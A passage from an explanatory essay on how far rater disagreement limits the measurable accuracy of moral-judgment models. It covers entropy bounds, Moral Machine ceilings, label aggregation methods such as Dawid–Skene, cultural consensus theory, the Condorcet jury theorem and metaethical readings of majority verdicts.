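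Estimating the unavoidable error directly from the observed vote shares gave 25.8%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. A method that corrects for the small number of raters gave 39.1%, which leaves none. Removing disagreement attributed to careless labelling lowered the first estimate to 19.7%. Inoshita concludes only that at least about a third of one representative classifier's error is unavoidable, because this held under every combination of methods.

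The corrected estimate of 39.1% was slightly higher than that classifier's error of 38.8%. No predictor can beat the true ceiling, so Inoshita treats such a result as a warning that the estimate is wrong or that test answers have leaked into training. Using the same votes to estimate the ceiling and to score the model can also give a misleading result, so Inoshita divided each item's raters into two groups, one for each purpose.

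Many moral datasets also have three to five raters per item, so a published ceiling without a range around it deserves similar suspicion.

Some researchers calculate ceilings from entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is. A unanimous question has an entropy of 0 bits and an evenly split yes-or-no question has 1 bit. Fano's inequality connects entropy to the error rate e:

H ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(K − 1)

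H is the entropy of raters' answers to the item, K is the number of possible answers, and h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answers split e to 1 − e. For a single yes-or-no item, the last term is zero and the inequality gives the exact minimum error. For example, a 60 to 40 split has an entropy of 0.971 bits, so the smallest error that satisfies the inequality is 40%.

The bound is looser in other cases. If the question had a third answer that nobody chose, the true minimum error would still be 40%, but Fano's inequality would give a lower bound of only 22%. Using the average entropy of a whole dataset also loosens the bound. For the survey of 100 dilemmas, the bound is 13%, while the exact minimum error is 19%. The exact formula is therefore the better choice when the vote shares are available.

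Fano's inequality still gives a limit on accuracy when only the entropy is available. BEST estimates the oracle's cross-entropy on the SCRUPLES pairs at 0.498 nats, or 0.72 bits, which is an estimate of the average entropy of the label distributions. The inequality then implies that no judge could match one random rater on more than about 80% of pairs. The oracle's macro F1 on the same pairs is higher, at 0.846, because the majority of several votes is easier to predict than a single vote.

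### Fifteen million Moral Machine decisions

With enough data, researchers can place the ceiling on accuracy between two measurements. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) fitted a neural network to 15,226,477 Moral Machine decisions about which of two groups of pedestrians a car should spare. The network's 42 inputs described the characters on each side, the car's lane and the crossing signal. After training on 80% of the decisions, it correctly predicted 76.8% of the rest.

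For comparison, the researchers built a lookup table that predicts, for each exact dilemma, whatever most visitors chose. It was right 80.4% of the time, which they call the "empirical upper bound". But as they point out, they scored the table on the same decisions they used to build it. When only one visitor had faced a dilemma, the table was certain to be right. This small-group bias again makes the figure too high.

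The network scored 76.8% on decisions it had never seen, so the ceiling can't be noticeably below that. For a judge that knows the dilemma but nothing about the visitor, the ceiling should be somewhere between 77% and 80%, and at most about four percentage points of the network's error were avoidable. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), an earlier version of the analysis by the same researchers, used 12,478,340 decisions and a slightly different network, which scored 77.4%.

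A much simpler model almost matched the network. It gave each type of character a value, added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally, and scored 75.6%. The researchers then looked for dilemmas where the simpler model's predictions differed most from the network's, and used them to find missing rules, such as a general preference for humans over animals. After four rounds, the simpler model matched the network's 76.8%.

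Agrawal and colleagues compared the model with the network instead of the raw votes because some of the votes were strange. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 recorded choices were to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% of visitors chose to kill the people. Agrawal and colleagues attributed this to noise, but hundreds of independent visitors would almost never produce such a result by chance. A recording fault or one visitor answering many times seems more likely. Either would violate the assumption of independent raters, and the lookup table would score higher for reproducing the result.

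### The ceiling for correlations

When raters score acts on a scale, researchers often measure a model's success by the correlation between its predictions and the ratings. The upper limit on this correlation is the square root of the ratings' reliability.

The derivation can start from the way Agrawal and colleagues describe data, as the sum of a predictable part f and independent random noise. Call the resulting rating y. Reliability is the share of the variance in y that comes from f, and it equals the correlation between two sets of ratings that have the same predictable part but separate noise. A perfect model would predict f exactly. Its correlation with the ratings would be

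Var(f) / (SD(f) × SD(y)) = SD(f) / SD(y) = √reliability

where Var is the variance and SD the standard deviation, its square root. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest correlation of 0.66 is an example. If nobody's underlying opinion had changed between the two rounds, a model that knew those opinions perfectly would correlate with one round of ratings at √0.66, or about 0.81. Taking 0.66 as the limit would repeat the mistake about agreement, because both rounds contain noise and the perfect model's predictions don't.

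Which variation counts as noise depends on what the model is predicting. If the model isn't told whose rating it is predicting, it can't predict one person's stable but unusual opinions any better than another person's inconsistency. The relevant reliability is then the correlation between different raters, which is usually lower than the correlation between one rater's repeated ratings. Averaging several raters' scores raises reliability because their individual differences partly cancel out.

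The upper limit for the survey of 100 dilemmas involves a similar square root. If we code yes as 1 and no as 0, two raters' answers correlate at about 0.50. A judge that reports the share of raters who would say yes correlates with one rater's answers at √0.50, or 0.71. A judge that has to answer yes or no reaches only 0.62, which corresponds to 81% accuracy.

### Majority verdicts and correct verdicts

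The 81% limit applies only to predicting a single rater's verdict. In the survey, a judge reaches it by always naming the population's majority verdict, so the same judge is 100% accurate at predicting the majority verdict.

The ceiling doesn't limit correctness either. Suppose the questions have correct answers, and the majority is right about the 60 easy ones but wrong about all 40 hard ones. A judge with perfect moral knowledge would side with the minority on the hard questions and match a random rater only 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 73% of the time. The judge at the ceiling would match 81% of the time but be right about only 60 of the questions, so choosing the judge that better predicts raters would select the one that is right less often.

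Disagreement limits how often raters can be correct. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) prove that the average rater's correctness is at most the square root of the raters' average agreement. Two raters who are both right must agree, so raters agree at least as often as they are both right. If one rater being right never makes another less likely to be right, both are right at least as often as the average correctness squared. In the survey, the average rater can therefore be right at most √0.751, or 87%, of the time.

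Xu and colleagues use this to test whether a model is more accurate than people when nobody knows the correct answers. They treat the model's agreement with the raters' combined label as a lower limit on the model's accuracy, and call the model superhuman if that exceeds the upper limit on the average rater's accuracy. For a yes-or-no question, their argument requires the model to be right at least half the time when the combined label is wrong. A model trained to reproduce the majority's moral verdicts may not meet this requirement, because it will tend to reproduce the majority's mistakes. The requirement may be reasonable for a model with some independent access to the answer.

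In the example where the majority is wrong about every hard question, the judge at the ceiling matches the population's majority label 100% of the time. That is well above 87%, so the judge would pass the test as superhuman, even though it would be right on only 60% of the questions, compared with 73% for the average rater.

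## What adding more raters achieves

The judge that wrongly passed as superhuman matched the majority label of an entire population. In practice, researchers estimate that label from a sample of raters. Adding raters improves the estimate by making the group's average more precise, but it doesn't make individual raters agree more often. If 1,000 people answer a question on which the population splits 60 to 40, the share on the majority's side will usually be within three percentage points of 60%, but two of those people chosen at random will still agree only 52% of the time.

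### The reliability of an average

Suppose raters score a set of acts on a scale. The reliability of a single rater's scores, ρ, is again the predictable share of their variance, which here is the part common to all raters. The rest is particular to the individual. Averaging k raters leaves the common part unchanged and divides the variance of the individual part by k. The reliability of the average is therefore

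ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which psychologists call the Spearman–Brown formula. If ρ is 0.2, the individual part has four times the variance of the common part. With five raters it has only 0.8 times as much, so reliability rises to 1/1.8, or 0.56. With 50 raters it has 0.08 times as much, and reliability is 0.93.

If a researcher recruited 50 new people from the same population, their average scores would correlate with the first group's at 0.93, but one person's scores would still have a reliability of only 0.2. A model that perfectly predicted the part of the scores that raters share would correlate at 0.96 (√0.93) with the 50-person average, but at only 0.45 (√0.2) with a single rater.

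The formula holds whether raters have settled differences of opinion or waver in their own answers, provided they are a random sample and answer independently. Even a highly reliable average near the middle of the scale could come either from raters who all gave an act middling scores or from two groups who gave it opposite scores.

### Small votes on hard cases

Reliability is calculated over all the items together, so it can be high even when the estimates for the hard items are poor. In the hypothetical survey of 100 dilemmas, two raters' answers correlate at about 0.50, and the formula gives an average of five raters a reliability of 0.83. But on a hard question that splits the population 60 to 40, the majority vote of five raters matches the population's majority only 68% of the time.

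| Population split | Vote of 5 finds the majority | Vote of 25 finds the majority | Raters needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 5 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1 |
| 75 to 25 | 90% | 99.7% | 9 |
| 60 to 40 | 68% | 85% | about 65 |
| 55 to 45 | 59% | 69% | about 270 |
| 51 to 49 | 52% | 54% | about 6,800 |

Halving the majority's lead roughly quadruples the number of raters needed to identify the majority view reliably. That number is about 750 for the pair of kidney patients that split participants 53 to 47. With the usual three to five raters per item, majority labels are least trustworthy on the questions that divide people most, though it may not matter which side of a 51 to 49 split is larger.

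### How many ratings a dataset needs

Researchers often collect ratings to find out which of two models is better. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) simulated this comparison using patterns from real datasets, including ratings of toxic and offensive posts. One artificial model drew its responses from the same distribution as the human raters. The other drew from a distorted version, so it was worse by design. The researchers then counted how many ratings a statistical test needed to detect the difference.

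Five to ten responses per item were too few for many common metrics. When the metric was the average gap between a model's mean score and the raters' mean score, even a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied categorical ratings instead of numerical scores. For every dataset they tried, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one metric, almost always with more than ten raters per item. They point out that the usual three to five raters per item comes from research on training models, not on evaluating them.

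Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, advise spending a budget on more items if the goal is to check whether a model matches the majority vote, and on more raters per item if the goal is to capture the range of opinion.

These simulations treated each rating as independent, but a strict rater tends to be strict about many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using DICES, a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They tried to detect a model with 30% of its responses randomly altered. On one metric that compares label distributions, 1,000 ratings in total were still enough, but the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100. With 20% of responses altered, 50,000 ratings were too few to detect the difference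 by accuracy against the majority vote. In a dataset of toxic comments, by contrast, one rater per item was the best use of a fixed number of ratings when measuring accuracy.

No single number of raters is therefore right for every dataset. These datasets concern safety, toxicity and offensiveness, but a dataset of hard moral cases would probably also need many raters per item. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether a language model can replace human raters, recommends at least 100 items and used three ratings per item in its main experiments. Its scores needed more items to stabilize when raters agreed less.

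Extra raters also help less when they follow different rules. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) reports simulations of people labelling objects in images. Consensus rose steeply with the first few raters and levelled off after about six to eight, but it was lower when the simulation mixed raters from two groups with different labelling conventions.

### Estimating a hidden true label

Instead of counting every vote equally, a researcher can estimate how reliable each rater is and give the better ones more weight. The standard method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, assumes that each item has one true label that nobody observes. It also assumes that each rater has fixed error rates, such as the chance of answering "acceptable" when the true label is "wrong". The usual procedure has four steps:

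1. Use the majority label of each item as its provisional true label.
2. For each rater, count how often they gave each answer when the provisional label was "wrong" and when it was "acceptable". These proportions are the rater's estimated error rates.
3. For each item, calculate how probable each possible true label is, given the raters' answers and their error rates.
4. Replace the provisional labels with these probabilities, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

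The calculation in the third step is

P(true label is k) ∝ πₖ × θ₁ₖ × θ₂ₖ × …

Here πₖ is the share of items whose true label is k, and θ₁ₖ is the probability that the first rater would give the answer they gave if the true label were k. The ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one.

Suppose two raters are each right 60% of the time and a third is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and both labels are equally common. The first two say an act is wrong and the third says it is acceptable. The probability of getting these three ratings is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 if the act is wrong and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144 if it is acceptable. The probability that the act is acceptable is therefore 0.144 / (0.036 + 0.144) = 80%, even though the raters voted 2 to 1 that it was wrong.

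MACE is a simpler model, which Homan and colleagues describe as a way to identify reliable workers on Mechanical Turk. It assumes that a rater either gives an item's true label or "spams", picking an answer out of personal habit regardless of the item. Each rater has a single trustworthiness score, the chance that they are not spamming. The procedure again alternates between estimating the labels from the scores and the scores from the labels.

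Both models assume that every item has a single true label and that, given that label, raters err independently. They also need most raters to do better than chance. In the Dawid–Skene model, the observed votes would be equally probable if every true label were reversed and every reliable rater were reliably wrong. Starting from the majority label steers the procedure towards the solution in which most raters are right, but the votes are no evidence for that solution over the reversed one.

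### Two camps of raters

These assumptions can make a moral minority look like a group of bad workers. Suppose 100 raters answer the survey's questions and, for simplicity, all agree on the 60 easy ones. On the 40 hard ones, the same 60 people always take one side and the other 40 always take the opposite side.

Starting from the majority labels, the Dawid–Skene procedure scores members of the larger camp as right 100% of the time and members of the smaller camp as right 60% of the time. It then assigns a probability of 100% to the larger camp's answer on every hard question, despite the 60 to 40 split among raters, and further iterations don't change the result. MACE would estimate that members of the smaller camp were spamming 80% of the time, since half of their random answers would be correct by chance.

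If the Dawid–Skene procedure had started from the smaller camp's answers, it would have settled on those answers and scored the larger camp at 60%. The first solution fits the data better only because it implies fewer errors. It treats 40 people as wrong on 40 questions each, which makes 1,600 errors instead of 2,400.

Members of the smaller camp always agree with each other. If they were making independent errors on 40% of questions, two of them would agree only about 52% of the time. Neither procedure checks for this clue that something is wrong. A developer who removed every rater with a low score would lose the whole smaller camp, and the remaining raters would have a perfect kappa.

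Repeating some of the questions, as the kidney studies did, would also help to tell the smaller camp from careless workers.

### Relabelling the Moral Foundations corpora

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, applied a version of the Dawid–Skene model to three collections of text labelled with the concerns of Moral Foundations Theory. The collections were Hoover and colleagues' tweets and two others containing Reddit comments and news passages, with more than 250,000 labels from nearly 700 people in total. The researchers stated the better-than-chance assumption explicitly, as a weak starting belief that raters identify each category correctly more often than not. For a yes-or-no question, their numbers imply an expected accuracy of 80% before any labels are counted.

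The researchers added one language model at a time as an extra rater and estimated its error rates along with the human raters'. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically ranked in the top quarter of raters. On average, these models missed 19.4% of the moral content that the procedure inferred was present, while people missed 52.7%. The models raised more false alarms, at 16.1% compared with 10.1% for people.

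These rates measure closeness to an inferred label that the language model helped to determine. The news collection has about 1.3 human labels per passage, so on most passages the model was one of only two raters. That could have raised its score, but GPT-5 mini still ranked near the middle of the human raters on three of the five concerns. In the Reddit collection, a high rank means only that the model did better than most of six people. On the broader question of whether a Reddit comment had any moral content, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick scored below the human average.

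The human miss rate may mean that people overlook moral language, as Skorski and Landowska conclude, or that they have a narrower idea of what counts as moral, like the students in Becker and colleagues' study of moralizing.

Skorski and Landowska looked for evidence beyond the votes by asking an independent expert to check posts in which a model had found much more moral content than people had. The expert agreed with the model in most cases. No human rater had marked any moral language in one post about whether France's president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". This is the right sort of evidence, though it can't confirm the overall error rates because the check covered only selected disagreements. As with the moralizing passages, the expert had definitions to check the labels against, so the result doesn't show whether language models are better than people at judging what is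 right.

### Testing whether one answer key fits

Dawid–Skene and MACE assume that the raters share a single set of true labels, and they produce such a set even when the assumption is false. Cultural consensus theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) introduced in *Culture as Consensus*, includes a test of this assumption. They developed the theory for anthropologists who question people about their culture without knowing the right answers in advance.

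Each rater has a competence, the probability of knowing the answer to a question. A rater who doesn't know guesses. For yes-or-no questions, if Mᵢⱼ is the share of questions on which raters i and j give the same answer, and Dᵢ and Dⱼ are their competences, then

2Mᵢⱼ − 1 = Dᵢ × Dⱼ

The left side rescales agreement in the same way as PABAK. With three or more raters, a researcher can work out everyone's competence from agreement alone. Suppose the rescaled agreement is 0.56 between Ann and Ben, 0.48 between Ann and Cara, and 0.42 between Ben and Cara. The square of Ann's competence is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so her competence is 0.8. Ben's is then 0.7 and Cara's is 0.6.

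If everyone's answers reflect one answer key, a single set of competences should account for the whole table of agreement between pairs of raters. Factor analysis checks this by splitting the table into patterns, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much of the agreement it accounts for. Researchers commonly require the first eigenvalue to be at least three times the second, and no rater should have a negative competence.

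Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who took a true-or-false general knowledge test with 40 questions. The first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about 5, so the data passed the test for a single answer key. Competences estimated from agreement correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the students' actual scores. The inferred answer key was right on 39 of the 40 questions, but it still marked as true the false statement that the star of *Spartacus* was named Burton, which most students believed.

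They also analysed how people in a Guatemalan town classified 27 diseases. When people judged which diseases are contagious, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%, so the townspeople shared a set of beliefs about contagion. When people judged which diseases need hot or cold remedies, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative values. The townspeople did not share a set of beliefs about these remedies, although anthropologists had often described the hot–cold system as a shared cultural belief.

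When there is a shared answer key, few raters are needed. With an average competence of 0.7, which means answering 85% of true-or-false questions correctly, nine raters can settle 95% of such questions with 99% confidence. Hard cases need many more raters because the equivalent competence is much lower. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, it is 0.2, even if the majority is right.

The test would detect the two camps of 60 and 40. Rescaled agreement is 1 within each camp and 0.2 between them, which gives eigenvalues of 64 and 36 (counting each rater's self-agreement as 1) and a ratio of 1.8, well below 3. If the survey had only the hard questions, there would be a single factor, but all 40 members of the smaller camp would have negative competences.

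But if the survey had 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones, the ratio would be about 9.5 with no negative competences, and the data would pass even though the camps were completely opposed on the 10 hard questions. A pass on a whole questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of consensus on its hardest questions.

Failing to reach the 3 to 1 ratio isn't decisive either. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) reports ratios as low as 2.62 on datasets including state capitals and trivia, and a consensus model still performed well on the datasets with ratios below 3. Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, propose checking directly whether the inferred answer key and competences predict people's responses. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023)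 extends the theory so that different subsets of raters can have different answer keys.

### Consensus about moral norms

Schuster, Brewis and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring community norms around women's empowerment in the West Bank*, applied the theory to questions closer to morality. They asked 392 Palestinians whether 60 statements about women's empowerment and gender-based violence were true or false. A single answer key fitted the women, but none fitted the whole sample, the men, or any subgroup of men they examined. A majority label for the whole sample would therefore have hidden the consensus among women and wrongly implied that the men agreed with each other. The researchers recruited people in streets and shops, so the result may not hold for the wider population. Some of the statements also concerned social conditions rather than right and wrong.

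*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) compared ten language models with people in ten countries, using answers to the World Values Survey. On ethical values and norms, the models' combined answer matched the human consensus on 34% of questions in the five countries the study classed as multicultural and on 50% in the other five. An answer one step away after rounding counted as a miss. On religious values, the match was 100% in the multicultural countries and 80% in the others, but the models agreed with one another more than people did. Pothugunta and Lalor caution that a high competence score in their study means closeness to the majority's pattern of answers, not better cultural knowledge.

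### From a shared answer to a correct one

With enough raters, these methods can establish a stable fact about a group, such as which verdict most members give or whether one answer key fits them all. Someone who thinks morality is simply what a community accepts could use such a fact to settle the moral question too, once they had chosen the community.

Anyone who thinks a community can be morally mistaken also needs a correct answer that doesn't depend on the group's opinion, and some reason to think that raters are more likely to be right than wrong on the question. The Condorcet jury theorem, which concerns when a larger vote is more likely to be correct, relies on a similar premise. Raters must also not share a mistake, since recruiting more students who thought Burton starred in *Spartacus* would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. Romney and colleagues could check that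 answer against the film's cast. To call the majority's verdict on the bullying teacher a moral fact, we would need comparable evidence that is independent of the votes.

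## Whether a majority is evidence of the right answer

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. It shows that a group choosing between two options can be right more often than any of its members, and that larger groups do better. If moral verdicts met the theorem's premises, even a 60 to 40 split among enough voters would be strong evidence of the correct answer.

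### The jury theorem

The theorem has three premises:

1. The voters all answer the same question, and one of the two options is correct regardless of how anyone votes.
2. The voters are independent, so learning that one of them is right doesn't change the chance that another is.
3. The voters are equally competent, and each one's chance p of being right is above one half.

With five voters, the majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right. The probability of this is

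10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Suppose five voters judge independently, and each is right with probability p. If p is 0.6, the chances of exactly three, four and five correct votes are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority is right 68% of the time. If p is 0.4, the majority is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than a single voter's 40%. With 25 voters the majority figures are 85% and 15%, and they approach 100% and 0% as the group grows.

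As with the Dawid–Skene model, we can't tell from the votes alone whether voters tend to be right or wrong. If a very large population of independent, equally competent voters splits 60 to 40, each voter's probability of being right, p, could be either 0.6 or 0.4. To infer the correct answer from the split, we would already have to know whether people tend to be right about this question.

### When voters make the same mistakes

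A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it doesn't make them independent in Condorcet's sense. Voters usually share evidence, a language and ways of thinking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry explains, and these common causes tend to make them right or wrong together. Jurors who all heard the same convincing liar testify will probably make the same mistake even if they never speak to each other.

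Suppose each voter is right with probability 0.7 on the three quarters of questions where circumstances are helpful, and with probability 0.3 on the remaining quarter, where something misleads everyone. The average competence is still 0.6.

| Number of voters | Independent, p = 0.6 | Independent, p = 0.4 | Shared circumstances, average p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 67% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 74% |
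| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 75% |

When its members share the same circumstances, a very large crowd is almost certainly right on the helpful questions and almost certainly wrong on the misleading ones, so its accuracy never rises above 75%.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe the independence premise as "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. According to the encyclopedia entry, the theorem requires that voters face questions on which they are right 70% of the time at least as often as questions on which they are right 30% of the time, and likewise for every other pair of rates equally far above and below 50%.

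The example in the table meets this condition, but the hypothetical survey of 100 dilemmas might not. If the majority is wrong on all 40 hard questions, only 40% of raters are right on each, and there are no questions with 60% right to balance them. The majority would then be right less often than a randomly chosen rater.

### Whether moral verdicts meet the premises

Raters of a moral scenario may be answering different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an election in which it is unclear whether people should choose the candidate who best promotes the public good or the one who best satisfies citizens' preferences. In the case of the bullying teacher, one rater may think about what the teacher owes the students and another about how much loyalty a friend can expect. Clearer wording could get raters to answer the same question, but that question might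 still have no correct answer.

Moral verdicts probably violate the premise of independence most badly. People who grew up in the same place learned about loyalty from similar parents, schools and films. Recruiting raters from many countries removes some of these shared influences, but not those common to all humans. In all 42 countries that Awad and colleagues studied, people approved of diverting a trolley more than of pushing someone in front of it. This agreement rules out local explanations, but it could still come from people everywhere noticing the same moral fact or from a shared aversion to pushing someone to their death.

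Public votes also influence later voters directly. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with Reddit dilemmas, seeing how others had voted made some participants doubt their verdicts and others surer of them. Among those who could still become more confident, 25.9% did so, compared with 8.6% in the control group. A running tally can therefore make later votes less independent and voters' stated confidence a worse guide to what they would have thought on their own.

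Competence is the hardest premise to check, because hard moral cases have no agreed answers to score raters against. Raters' scores on easy cases, such as whether cruelty for fun is wrong, would be weak evidence of how well they judge hard ones.

History doesn't provide a neutral test of whether majorities are right about moral questions either. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, point to past justifications of slavery and to present-day prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe. Anyone who agrees that these views are wrong must conclude that majorities have been incompetent on some moral questions, but that conclusion rests on their own moral judgment rather than on independent evidence.

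### What a 60 to 40 split would mean

Whether there is a correct answer for a majority to find is a question in metaethics, the study of the nature of moral judgments. Suppose 60% of people think the teacher should report the friend and 40% think the teacher should stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes several views that imply different interpretations of this split.

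Moral realists believe in moral truths that don't depend on what people think or do. One of them, Richard Boyd, holds that everyone who uses the word "good" in a moral context is talking about the same objective property. On this view, if people split 60–40 on a moral question, the two sides contradict each other, as they would if they disagreed about the age of the Earth. At least 40% of people are therefore mistaken, and perhaps 60% are.

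Some realists accept that certain moral questions have no determinate answer. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, points out that if it is indeterminate whether an act is permissible, then those who say it definitely is and those who say it definitely isn't are both wrong. Neither "permissible" nor "impermissible" would then be a correct label for that act in a dataset.

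Relativists think the truth of a moral claim depends on a set of standards, often those of the speaker's culture. If the 60% and the 40% belong to groups with different standards, they could both be right, and the majority label would only show which group is larger. If they share the same standards, one side has misapplied them, and the majority might be evidence of what those standards require. In another version of relativism, both sides judge the same claim, but its truth depends on the standards of whoever assesses it. On that view, a developer who grades a model against the majority label is choosing whose standards to use.

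Constructivists think people construct moral facts, for example through shared social norms. The jury theorem can apply to such facts if society had settled the norm before the vote. Raters would then be giving evidence about an existing norm, as the Guatemalan townspeople did when they said which diseases they considered contagious. If the vote itself created the norm, the majority would be right by definition, and the theorem wouldn't be needed to explain why.

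Expressivists hold that moral judgments express attitudes, such as disapproval, instead of describing facts. On this view, the split is a clash between people who want the teacher to do different things. An expressivist can still say that the majority is wrong, but this expresses another attitude rather than reporting that the majority missed a fact.

On all these views, the population has a majority verdict that a model could learn to predict. The views differ on whether that verdict is evidence of anything beyond what most of the population thinks.

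### The argument from disagreement

The philosopher John Mackie argued in 1977 that the amount of moral disagreement counts against moral realism. He thought that different ways of life explain the variation in moral codes better than the idea that most societies have badly misperceived objective values. For example, he thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. Scientists disagree too, but Mackie attributed their disagreements to inadequate evidence.

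The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this argument doesn't rule out moral facts, since people could absorb their morals from their way of life whether or not such facts exist. The argument does weaken the case for treating a majority as evidence, because a majority verdict would mainly indicate how most people live.

Disagreement is a more serious problem for realists if it would persist among well-informed, impartial people who reasoned carefully. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias proposed a real example. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett had studied why some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. They traced the difference to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to minor insults. Many settlers in the South were descended from herders, whose reputation for retaliation helped deter cattle thieves.

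Northerners and Southerners don't seem to disagree about any fact that would settle whether an insult justifies violence. But Doris and Plakias present the case tentatively, and critics reply that neither group may have examined its moral beliefs systematically.

Enoch accepts that factual mistakes can't explain all moral disagreement. He finds it very unlikely, for instance, that teaching a Nazi about the physiology of pain would turn him into a supporter of human rights. But moral questions are complicated, and people reason badly, fail to imagine other people's situations and believe what suits them. All of this could produce widespread disagreement even if there are objective moral truths.

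Enoch puts particular weight on self-interest. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that people in rich countries should give away nearly all their money to relieve famine, and almost everyone rejects this. Enoch argues that this rejection would be easy to explain even if Singer and Unger were right, because accepting their view would mean either giving up most of one's possessions or admitting to being a terrible person.

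This is a good defence of realism, but it also gives realists a reason to distrust majorities. A shared self-interest can lead many people to the same mistake, and this could happen as easily on a question that splits people 95 to 5 as on one that splits them 60 to 40. A majority is better evidence when its members have nothing to gain from their verdict, and better still when the verdict goes against their interests.

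A split can also be a reason for doubt without showing which side is wrong. Sarah McGrath argues that you don't know a moral claim is true if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that you are. When raters split 60 to 40, this applies to the majority as much as to the minority. The argument is weaker when only a few people dissent, because McGrath treats being an outlier as some evidence of being less reliable.

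### Asking experts

Instead of holding a large vote, one could ask fewer but more competent people. If the jury theorem's premises held, an expert who was right 80% of the time would do better than the majority of five voters who were each right 60% of the time, though slightly worse than the majority of 25 such voters. However, choosing experts requires knowing how competent they are. The political philosopher David Estlund objects to rule by experts partly because nobody can identify the more competent people beyond reasonable doubt.

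Moral philosophers are obvious candidates, since they have spent years thinking about such questions. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, most respondents favoured diverting a trolley from five people towards one. More opposed than supported pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. In the 42-country study, the public also approved of diverting the trolley, but split almost evenly on pushing the man.

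Philosophers may have better reasons for rejecting the push, or they may have learned to reject it from the same teachers and textbooks. If the second explanation is right, hundreds of philosophers' votes are much weaker evidence than hundreds of independent votes would be.

Researchers can test expertise without knowing the right answers by varying the order of dilemmas, because the correct answer to one shouldn't depend on which came before it. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of such experiments, includes a 2012 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman. They gave pairs of scenarios in different orders to 324 philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside academia. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's.

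The review finds that the order of the cases mostly affects judgments of close cases, and that people seem more willing to make a later judgment stricter than more lenient. Someone who has just condemned pushing the man may then hesitate to approve of diverting the trolley. The published studies probably exaggerate the effect, but the reviewer thinks it is real.

If every member of a panel sees the dilemmas in the same order, that order becomes another shared cause of error. Randomising the order would prevent the shared bias, though individual philosophers would still be inconsistent. The experiment tests only one weakness, in quick survey answers, so philosophers may do better when they have months to write and criticise arguments. That could be a reason to have them write the criteria for a moral judge instead of voting.

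### Discussing before voting

Discussion could make people more competent by exposing factual mistakes and considerations they had missed. It also makes them less independent, because they then rely on the same information and arguments.

Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, studied discussion at two live events. In the larger study, in Buenos Aires, 3,288 people in groups of three judged four scenarios: siblings who have sex, parents who smother a crying baby to save their family from soldiers, an abortion at 20 weeks, and researchers who delete an apparently self-aware AI program that has asked them not to. Participants privately rated how acceptable each action was, from 0 to 10. They had two minutes to discuss it and agree on a shared rating if they could, then privately rated it again.

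The reported statistics imply that groups reached a consensus in about 73% of debates. They did so more often when their initial ratings were close together, when the people with the most extreme views were unsure of them, and when the person in the middle was confident. The initial ratings of these middle members, whom the researchers call "confident grays", had the most influence on the group's answer. Navajas and colleagues conclude that groups reached agreement by mediating between opposing views rather than giving in to a majority.

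The discussions changed people's minds. Among participants with the most extreme rating in their group, 45.5% changed their rating afterwards, compared with 12.8% in a control experiment without discussion. But the groups didn't consistently become more moderate. Their average private rating moved away from the middle of the scale in 41.1% of debates and towards it in 42.5%.

The crowd as a whole didn't converge either. The average rating moved by at most 0.7 points on any scenario, and private ratings became slightly more spread out on three of the four. Much of the apparent consensus was therefore local to each group of three, and someone outside the group could still hold the opposite view.

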